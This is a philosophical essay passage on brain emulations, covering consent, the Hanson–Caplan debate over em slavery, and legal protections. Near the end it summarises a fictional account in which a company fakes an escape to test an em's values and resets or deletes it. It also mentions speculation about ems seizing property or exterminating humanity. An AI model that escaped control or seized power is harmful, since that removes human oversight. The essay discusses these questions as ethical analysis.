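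Circumstances shaped the outsider's attitudes too. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that changes in habits and attitudes owe less to moral progress than people think, and more to people adapting to new situations. Our ancestors would have found many of our habits shocking. Even the dread of death, which underlies much human horror at spurs, comes from evolution. It helped our ancestors stay alive long enough to raise children, and evolution would have favoured it for that reason however bad death actually is. If a preference loses all authority because something other than good reasons produced it, then human preferences lose their authority along with those of ems.

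A better test may be whether the preference serves whoever shaped it. Nobody made humans fear death in order to profit from that fear. But an employer who breeds a workforce that doesn't mind being reset saves money with each reset, so we have good reason to distrust the workforce's opinion of resets. By the same test, we should distrust a human owner who sincerely believes that his ems don't mind, and perhaps also a human worker who wants to ban spurs because they have taken his job.

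### Agreement that somebody has arranged

An em's consent can matter as permission, which leaves the em with less to complain about afterwards. It can also be evidence that what the em agreed to is good for it, because people usually know something about their own good. Selection and training affect these two roles differently.

Suppose an employer interviews a thousand people and scans the one who least minds the idea of being reset. Nobody has tampered with her views, which she has held since school, so her agreement is as much her own as anyone's, and it gives the employer permission. But it is poor evidence that resets are harmless, because the employer chose her for that answer and ignored the other 999. The same is true when selected ems accept being ended.

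Suppose the employer instead starts with Ana, who dreads resets, and alters her until she doesn't. Hanson doubts that anybody could usefully redesign an em completely, but he forecasts about a thousand useful "mind tweaks". If Ana asked for the tweak, her agreement to resets is still her own, like that of a nervous passenger who takes a pill before agreeing to fly. If she didn't ask for it, the employer has in effect agreed on her behalf, so her agreement doesn't give him permission and is very little evidence about whether resets harm her.

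Ordinary training lies somewhere between these cases. A firm might raise an em from childhood among people who speak of resets the way humans speak of sleep. Human parents also pass on their attitudes, and we don't usually say that a farmer's daughter cannot really choose farming. But her parents presumably want her to be happy, and she can meet people who live differently, whereas the firm wants the em to accept resets and can choose everyone the em meets.

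A court could load the last copy of Ana saved before the tweak, show her what she has become, and ask whether she approves, which is impossible with a human. Her approval would make it much easier to believe that the change was in her interest, while if she were appalled, the later Ana's contentment would count for less. But the earlier Ana isn't always the better judge. She may know nothing of what the later Ana has learned, just as few adults would want their sixteen-year-old selves to be able to veto their marriages. The court would also have to decide what to do with the earlier Ana afterwards.

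Saved states also make consent easy to fake. An owner could load the same file again and again, varying the hour, the wording and the mood in the room until one copy of Ana agreed. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one yes in 300 attempts would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

He could then delete the copies who refused and start work with the one who agreed. She would truthfully say that she had chosen this freely. If all the copies are Ana, she refused perhaps a hundred times or more before agreeing, and nobody would accept a contract obtained that way from a human. If they are different people, the one who agreed has consented only for herself, not for anyone else he starts from the original file. Either way, a recording of an em saying yes proves little without a record of how many times somebody asked.

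Even an untouched em asked only once may have no real choice. With wages so close to the cost of hardware, an em that refused standard terms might soon be unable to pay to keep running. Hanson also expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, which would give a miserable em an escape that a stolen copy in a locked room lacks. But if the only alternatives to a daily reset are suicide and death from lack of money, agreeing to the reset shows only that the em prefers it to death.

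Human law does not enforce an agreement to sell oneself into slavery, partly because outsiders cannot tell whether the person agreed freely. A law for ems could similarly forbid torture regardless of what the em said, but allow resets for an em that asked for them before anyone altered it. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to treat ending a spur like a reset or like torture, and most humans might give the opposite answer to most ems.

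## Whether reluctance would restrain the owners of ems

Owners who felt no reluctance might still treat their ems well if it earned them more money. In 2016 Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan debated on their blogs whether it would. Caplan expects owners to enslave most ems, while Hanson expects most ems to be free workers because slavery wouldn't be profitable in most jobs.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan reaches his forecast in five steps:

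1. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, and people feel only a little of it for other animals.
2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in. If neither morality nor law stopped them, they would decide out of self-interest.
3. They would choose docile people. The only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much that worker can do.
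4. Copying would tell him. He could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieved. He could then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did any less.
5. Nothing would later reverse this. Treating ems well would cost more and more as their numbers grew, and docile ems wouldn't organise a rebellion.

Caplan doesn't intend this as a warning, because he thinks ems wouldn't be conscious and would feel no more than paper does in a shredder, so humans would become fabulously rich without harming anyone. In *What the Future Holds* he compares robots without mental states to his toaster, which doesn't envy him.

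One of Caplan's readers objected that threats work only on a being that can feel. But an em would react to a threat as the scanned person would have, whether or not it could feel, and an owner needs only the reaction. Caplan's forecast could therefore come true even if he is wrong about consciousness, and in that case it would be a catastrophe.

Caplan (2016) expects people to treat ems worse than other mammals, and more like characters in a videogame. This first step of his argument has some support. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that somebody is a machine. A reader replied that fiction is very weak evidence, and mentioned a story in which a character is racked with guilt after hurting a small robot that shrieks and bleeds. In the surveys, which are better evidence, people placed a copied brain nearer to an ant than to a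 chimpanzee. But many people gave up money to spare a chatbot, which few players would do for a videogame character.

### The first volunteers

Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would be destructive, so the first people scanned would either see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or die against their will. He adds in *The Future of Slavery* that they would be volunteers with high incomes, at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. A successful surgeon, for example, would have little reason to give up her body to become a slave.

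However, her expectations protect her em only if somebody enforces them after she dies. Some volunteers, such as a man with a month to live, might accept poor terms. Hanson expects the next scans to be of promising young children, who could hardly negotiate.

A company might not need to promise its volunteers anything. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that averages the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers into one composite mind. None of the volunteers would wake up as the em, so none would have a selfish reason to ask how the company planned to treat it.

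Hanson concedes that he can't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery would stay the same. He also concedes that a shortage of willing or captive people wouldn't protect anyone. If slavery were legal and an owner enslaved even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector. Historically, slave populations usually shrank unless wars replenished them, because high interest rates made it unprofitable to raise children for future labour. An owner of ems could copy an adult instead.

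### Whether slavery would pay

Hanson's argument therefore depends on low demand for slaves. He forecasts that free ems would work for little more than the cost of running them, so owners would save little by using slaves instead.

Let $w$ be a free em's wage and $c$ the cost of running it. Let $m$ be what an owner spends on watching and guarding a slave, and $d$ the share of output lost because slaves are less motivated. If competition keeps the value of a free em's output close to its wage, owning a slave is more profitable than hiring only if

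$$(1-d)\,w - c - m > 0$$

Even if guarding cost nothing, slavery would pay only while $d < 1 - c/w$.

| How far wages exceed running costs | Loss of output that would make slavery unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% |

In his review of Hanson's book, the writer Peter McCluskey asked whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thought Hanson hinted at 50%. An owner could then profit from a sullen workforce, whereas at 1% he would lose money if slaves were even slightly less keen than free workers.

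A reader of Hanson's post on slavery points out that thin margins also make small scruples matter more. If customers would pay $101 for something made by free ems and only $100 for the same thing made by slaves, most firms would choose free labour. But the reader also suggests that an owner could save on guards by raising one em in a brutally punishing environment, copying it, and only pretending that he would punish the copies. This would spread the cost of making the first em afraid over thousands of copies.

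### Whether pain would work

Hanson distinguishes several ways of controlling a worker. Under full control, the owner decides nearly everything and enforces those decisions with pain, as on galleys, in silver mines and in cotton fields. Under mixed control, the slave makes many of the detailed decisions, rarely suffers deliberate pain, and keeps some earnings, with which he or she might eventually buy freedom. Mixed control was more common in complex jobs, where a resentful worker can do more damage and a willing one can add more. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex. He thinks owners who wanted a hold over their workers could get most of the benefit by lending them money.

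Hanson also notes that employers in advanced economies hardly ever use pain. Caplan answers that they can't, because their workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan says that they worked very hard and quickly produced a bomb. Hanson replies that Soviet and Nazi slaves were generally unproductive. Caplan responds that the camps existed to crush enemies rather than to produce anything.

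The Soviet bomb project is a poor test of what fear can do, because the scientists also had privileges, prestige and patriotic reasons to succeed, and spies had given them American designs. But it does show that some people can do difficult intellectual work under threat of death.

Caplan's point about information is stronger. A slave owner who doesn't know how much his slaves can produce has to guess at a quota. If he threatens to execute everyone who produces less than the top tenth, he must kill nine slaves in ten. An owner of ems could first find out the most one em can produce, then demand nearly that much from all its copies.

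This threat works much better in jobs where results vary little, because even a hard worker has bad days. Suppose results follow a bell curve, and an owner sets each quota two standard deviations below the em's average at full effort. An em that always does its best will then miss the quota about 2% of the time. If it checks an average of 100 invoices an hour with a standard deviation of 2, the quota is 96, which it would never reach at half effort. But a research em might average 10 useful results a year with a standard deviation of 4. Its quota is then 2, which it would still meet about three years in four at half effort, so the threat has little control over it.

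Caplan could say that docile ems wouldn't slack. In his reply to Hanson, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson replies that owners would value docility that highly only if rebellions were frequent and costly, and that docile people are rarely the best at creative or persuasive work. Slaves would be at a disadvantage against free ems, either because they rebelled or because they were docile.

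In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. Caplan had checked passages from five random pages of Hanson's book and judged it about 80% wrong. Hanson counted the same verdicts and got 63%, which he says would fall to 31% if Caplan gave up the idea that ems would be robot-like.

### What the history of slavery supports

Hanson based part of his case on a quick review of the history of slavery, from which he concluded that no ancient society came close to enslaving everyone. The economic historian Bradley Hansen found several mistakes in that review in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), though he admitted that he did not know what an em was.

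Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, but Hansen says they were at least 25% even in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson wrote that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. Hansen cites interviews in which up to 10% of former slaves said their father was white, and concludes that nobody knows the true figure. He also objects to Hanson's treatment of indentured servitude as a temporary form of slavery. Hanson suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors who could work off their price, but Hansen answers that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves.

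This makes a large slave sector easier to imagine, though it doesn't show that owners would enslave nearly all ems. In South Carolina, slaves outnumbered free people. If credit was available, it is more likely that full control was especially productive on plantations, which is Hanson's other explanation and the one he preferred. Ems who did equally uniform work would be in a similar position. Owners also fathered children with enslaved women who could not refuse them, which no theory of efficient labour covers.

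### Sympathy or productivity

The two economists disagree most deeply about what protects workers now. Caplan thinks sympathy protects them a great deal. He says that the United States would not invade and enslave Canada even if doing so were profitable, and that few Americans would even consider it. He is pessimistic about ems because he expects people not to sympathize with them, in which case only a law could protect them. Hanson takes the economics literature to show that sympathy has a real but minor influence on courts, and that employers treat skilled workers well largely because good treatment works. He thinks ems could escape torture even if nobody cared about them.

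How people would feel about ems therefore matters much more if Caplan is right. If Hanson is right, most ems might have tolerable working conditions even if a survey found that nobody pitied them.

But Hanson's argument about pain and forced labour doesn't extend to copying, ending or resetting an em, because these acts can make a business more productive. A reset, for example, restores a surgeon's concentration, which torture might ruin. A firm that gave up slavery might lose a few per cent in profit, but on Hanson's estimate a firm that gave up spurs would have to compete with rivals whose costs were half its own or less. So even if Hanson is right about slavery, moral feeling, law or the ems' own refusal might be the only things that would stop a firm from ending a spur when its working day is over.

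Caplan's claim that nothing would later reverse em slavery is also open to doubt, partly because of a calculation that he made against Hanson. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property. Because fast ems live through so many generations in one human year, he put the chance of a seizure within that year at around 40%. With a hundred generations, it is

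$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

The same arithmetic applies to slavery, which would be unlikely to last for many calendar years if each generation had even a small chance of ending it. Caplan avoids this conclusion by assuming that docile ems would have almost no chance of ending it. Caplan (2016) reported after a public debate that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation, and Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. If that happened, no humans would be left to feel reluctant, and any owners of ems would be ems themselves.

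### When the manager is also an em

Ems would probably do most of the supervising. In a comment on Caplan's post, McCluskey points out that a human owner who checked on an ordinary em once a day would leave it alone for three or four years of its own time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. Top em managers might work for millennia between inspections. He thinks a company that allowed them no discretion would be too slow to compete.

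He also expects em managers to empathise with em workers for the same reason human managers empathise with human workers. An em that thought ems had no experiences worth caring about would have no reason to care about its own future.

However, people can hurt others while knowing how it feels. Caplan notes that plantation owners selected overseers for their lack of sympathy, and many of the drivers who set the pace in the fields were slaves themselves. An owner of ems would need to find only one sufficiently harsh manager, because he could copy that manager for every team.

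A kind manager who was used to making spurs might be horrified to see one in pain, yet end it without hesitation at the close of the workday. McCluskey's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that ems would be protected from cruelty than from termination.

### Turning a feeling into a rule

An owner's scruples protect only his own ems. To protect the others, people who feel reluctant would have to put economic pressure on owners who don't. Customers could apply some of that pressure by paying a little more for goods made by free ems. Goods made without spurs would cost perhaps two or three times as much, and far fewer customers would buy them. Customers would also need somebody to check the sellers' claims.

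The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that worries about the vulnerability of emulations concern institutional design more than individual ethics. The ease of copying supports his view, because one owner's kindness can't protect the copies that other people hold, while a working system of licences and inspections could cover every holder of a saved state.

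Such institutions could adopt Anders Sandberg's advice to treat emulations as though they can suffer. He told Live Science that this might mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or simulating them without pain systems.

People who are sure that ems feel nothing could also accept a rule against cruelty. In a post about the ethics of emulation, Sandberg mentions Immanuel Kant's view that animals don't matter in themselves but a man who kicks a dog is still cruel. Someone like Caplan could support a ban on torturing ems because of what torture does to the torturer.

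Sandberg's approach is harder to apply to ending an em than to hurting one. He warns that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that we have a duty to look after. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he reasons that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human in some condition, it is wrong to do it to an emulation in the same condition. Researchers might then accumulate many emulated patients who use resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

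Storing these patients would cost much less than running them, but Gizmodo reports that Sandberg also asked whether we would store such an emulation indefinitely. He told Live Science that it is uncertain whether scientists may shelve a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of his paper, lists when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation among his questions. A laboratory can be told fairly clearly to avoid unnecessary pain, but Sandberg offers nothing as clear about when it may switch an em off.

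Bradley and Saad are more definite about deletion. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds the composite mind, an em called Emma (not the Emma in Caviola's experiments). Before selling her labour, OpenMind wants to be sure that she is safe, so it makes her believe that she has escaped, watches what she does, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she chooses badly. It also resets her to her most productive states. For many office tasks, these are states in which she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant vacation. By the time she goes on general sale, she and her copies have lived through more than ten billion years of testing.

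Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which OpenMind wrongs Emma, including wrongful destruction. They accept that a person might survive having her memory erased or being split in two. But OpenMind routinely deletes entire copies, leaving nothing of the person. They add that if Emma could otherwise have lived indefinitely, she might lose far more by being deleted than a human usually loses by dying.

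OpenMind could plead self-defence, since an em with the wrong values might be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the copies it deleted were still too confused to threaten anybody. They compare deleting the later ones to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could one day lead to a catastrophe. OpenMind also created the danger itself. It might do better to argue that Emma's life was so bad that ending it was a kindness, but it would have to admit to everything that had made it so bad.

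The comparison with scientists is less persuasive for an em that has shown, in a realistic test, that it would kill people if it could. Many people would want to stop such an em, but OpenMind could pause it and keep the file, which would remove the danger without erasing anyone.

The story is fiction, but its testers reset and delete Emma partly out of fear, a motive that hardly figures in the debate over slavery. Fear can overcome sympathy more easily than greed can. Someone who would refuse to erase a harmless em for money might quickly erase one that seemed likely to hurt their children. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating minds like Emma until they have solved these problems. In the story, employees who raise ethical concerns tend to leave the company quietly, and the public, which wants the benefits, mostly ignores the question.

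Any rule would also have to hold in most places. A country that banned spurs might lose its industry to one that allowed them, and even a modest advantage in growth compounds quickly. Carl Shulman argues in a 2010 paper that superorganisms, which are self-sacrificing groups of copies, could become powerful enough to override human values, but could also make global coordination easier. A superorganism could probably get all its members to keep a promise that rival countries would break. But it would be unlikely to support a ban on spurs, because its members' willingness to be terminated would be one of its main strengths.

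### Slaves and hens

The abolition of slavery shows that sympathy can outweigh profit. Campaigners in London founded a committee against the slave trade in 1787. The British Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, although it made most former slaves work as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Historians dispute how profitable the sugar islands still were, but the planters certainly valued their slaves. Parliament gave the slaves nothing and paid the planters £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending.

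The campaign against slavery succeeded partly by widening people's idea of who counted morally. Its emblem showed a kneeling man in chains who asked, "Am I not a man and a brother?" People who thought of slaves as livestock could discover their mistake by talking to a slave or by reading the memoirs of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave. Ems could also write memoirs, and some of their readers might remember them as human beings, an advantage Equiano lacked. But readers would have to believe that an em could feel, and Equiano's human face and voice had helped convince people that he could.

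Slaves also helped end slavery by escaping, testifying and rebelling. A huge revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery couldn't continue. Rebellion would be harder for ems, because an owner could stop a rebellious workforce with one command and restart it from a file saved before the rebellion began. If an em escaped, the owner could start another from its saved state the same day.

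A movement to free the ems might also lack the time to succeed. It took 51 years to get from the London committee to the end of the apprenticeships, while Hanson's em era might be over in a year or two, so biological humans would hardly have time to hold an election. Caplan doubts that an em economy would even double the world's growth rate. If he is right, the movement would have decades to grow, which makes his own forecast of permanent slavery less secure.

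Farm animals are a less encouraging precedent. Nearly everyone believes that pigs and hens can feel pain, and most people say they dislike cruelty. Even so, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, after keeping many of them in conditions that would shock the people who eat them. Caplan says that ems, like farm animals, would be bred for docility. If people who accept that hens suffer still buy the cheapest eggs, convincing people that ems suffer might not much change how they treat them.

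Yet people often vote for protections that they don't pay for when they shop. In 2018, about 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on selling eggs from caged hens and meat from tightly confined pigs and calves, though most American hens lived in cages at the time. A shopper who pays extra for one box of eggs changes almost nothing and may be paying more than her neighbours, whereas a law makes everyone pay and gets hens out of cages. Many people who would use cheap spurs might likewise vote for rules to protect them.

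Such rules would probably deal with suffering first. The law about farm animals mostly regulates how people keep and kill them, and hardly ever forbids the killing. American law requires slaughterhouses to make cattle and pigs insensible to pain before killing them, but it doesn't cover chickens, which make up the great majority of land animals killed in the United States. A parliament might similarly require firms to end spurs painlessly but let them end as many as they liked.

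The comparison with animals is too pessimistic in some ways. Unlike an animal, an em could hire a lawyer, explain what it objected to, and appear on television. Ems also aren't needed for food, and a firm might lose nothing if it stopped hurting them. But people can eat only so much meat, while there is no similar limit on the work they might want from spurs.

### What the law might make of an em

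Hanson's volunteers expect protection because they live in a world that forbids slavery, but existing bans may not cover ems. In 2012, a federal court in California dismissed a lawsuit that accused the marine park company SeaWorld of holding five orcas as slaves. The judge ruled that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, applies only to persons, so an em's lawyer would first have to show that the em was a person.

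Some American states have already made this harder. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 also proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying or owning property. The legislators were presumably thinking of chatbots, not copied people. A court might decide that an em isn't artificial intelligence, since its intelligence came from a human being, but an owner's lawyers would argue the opposite.

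Laws written for other purposes could require a company to erase an em. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A scan of a living person's brain would almost certainly be that person's personal data. BioDave, the surviving original, might therefore be able to demand that a company erase DigiDave, and the company might be breaking the law if it refused.

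Full personhood would also cause difficulties. Sandberg asked in the interview with Live Science how a country should allocate votes if people could gain extra votes by copying themselves. If every instance had a vote, a firm could start a million copies of a loyal em just before an election about the rights of ems. If each family of copies shared one vote, a million ems with different jobs and experiences would have no more voting power than one human.

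Lawmakers could protect ems without deciding whether they are persons. A dog isn't a person in any American state, yet every state punishes cruelty to dogs. A law against cruelty to ems could work the same way, and would give prosecutors a reason to look inside a data centre. It might not save many spurs, however, because in most places the owner of a healthy dog can still have it painlessly put down.
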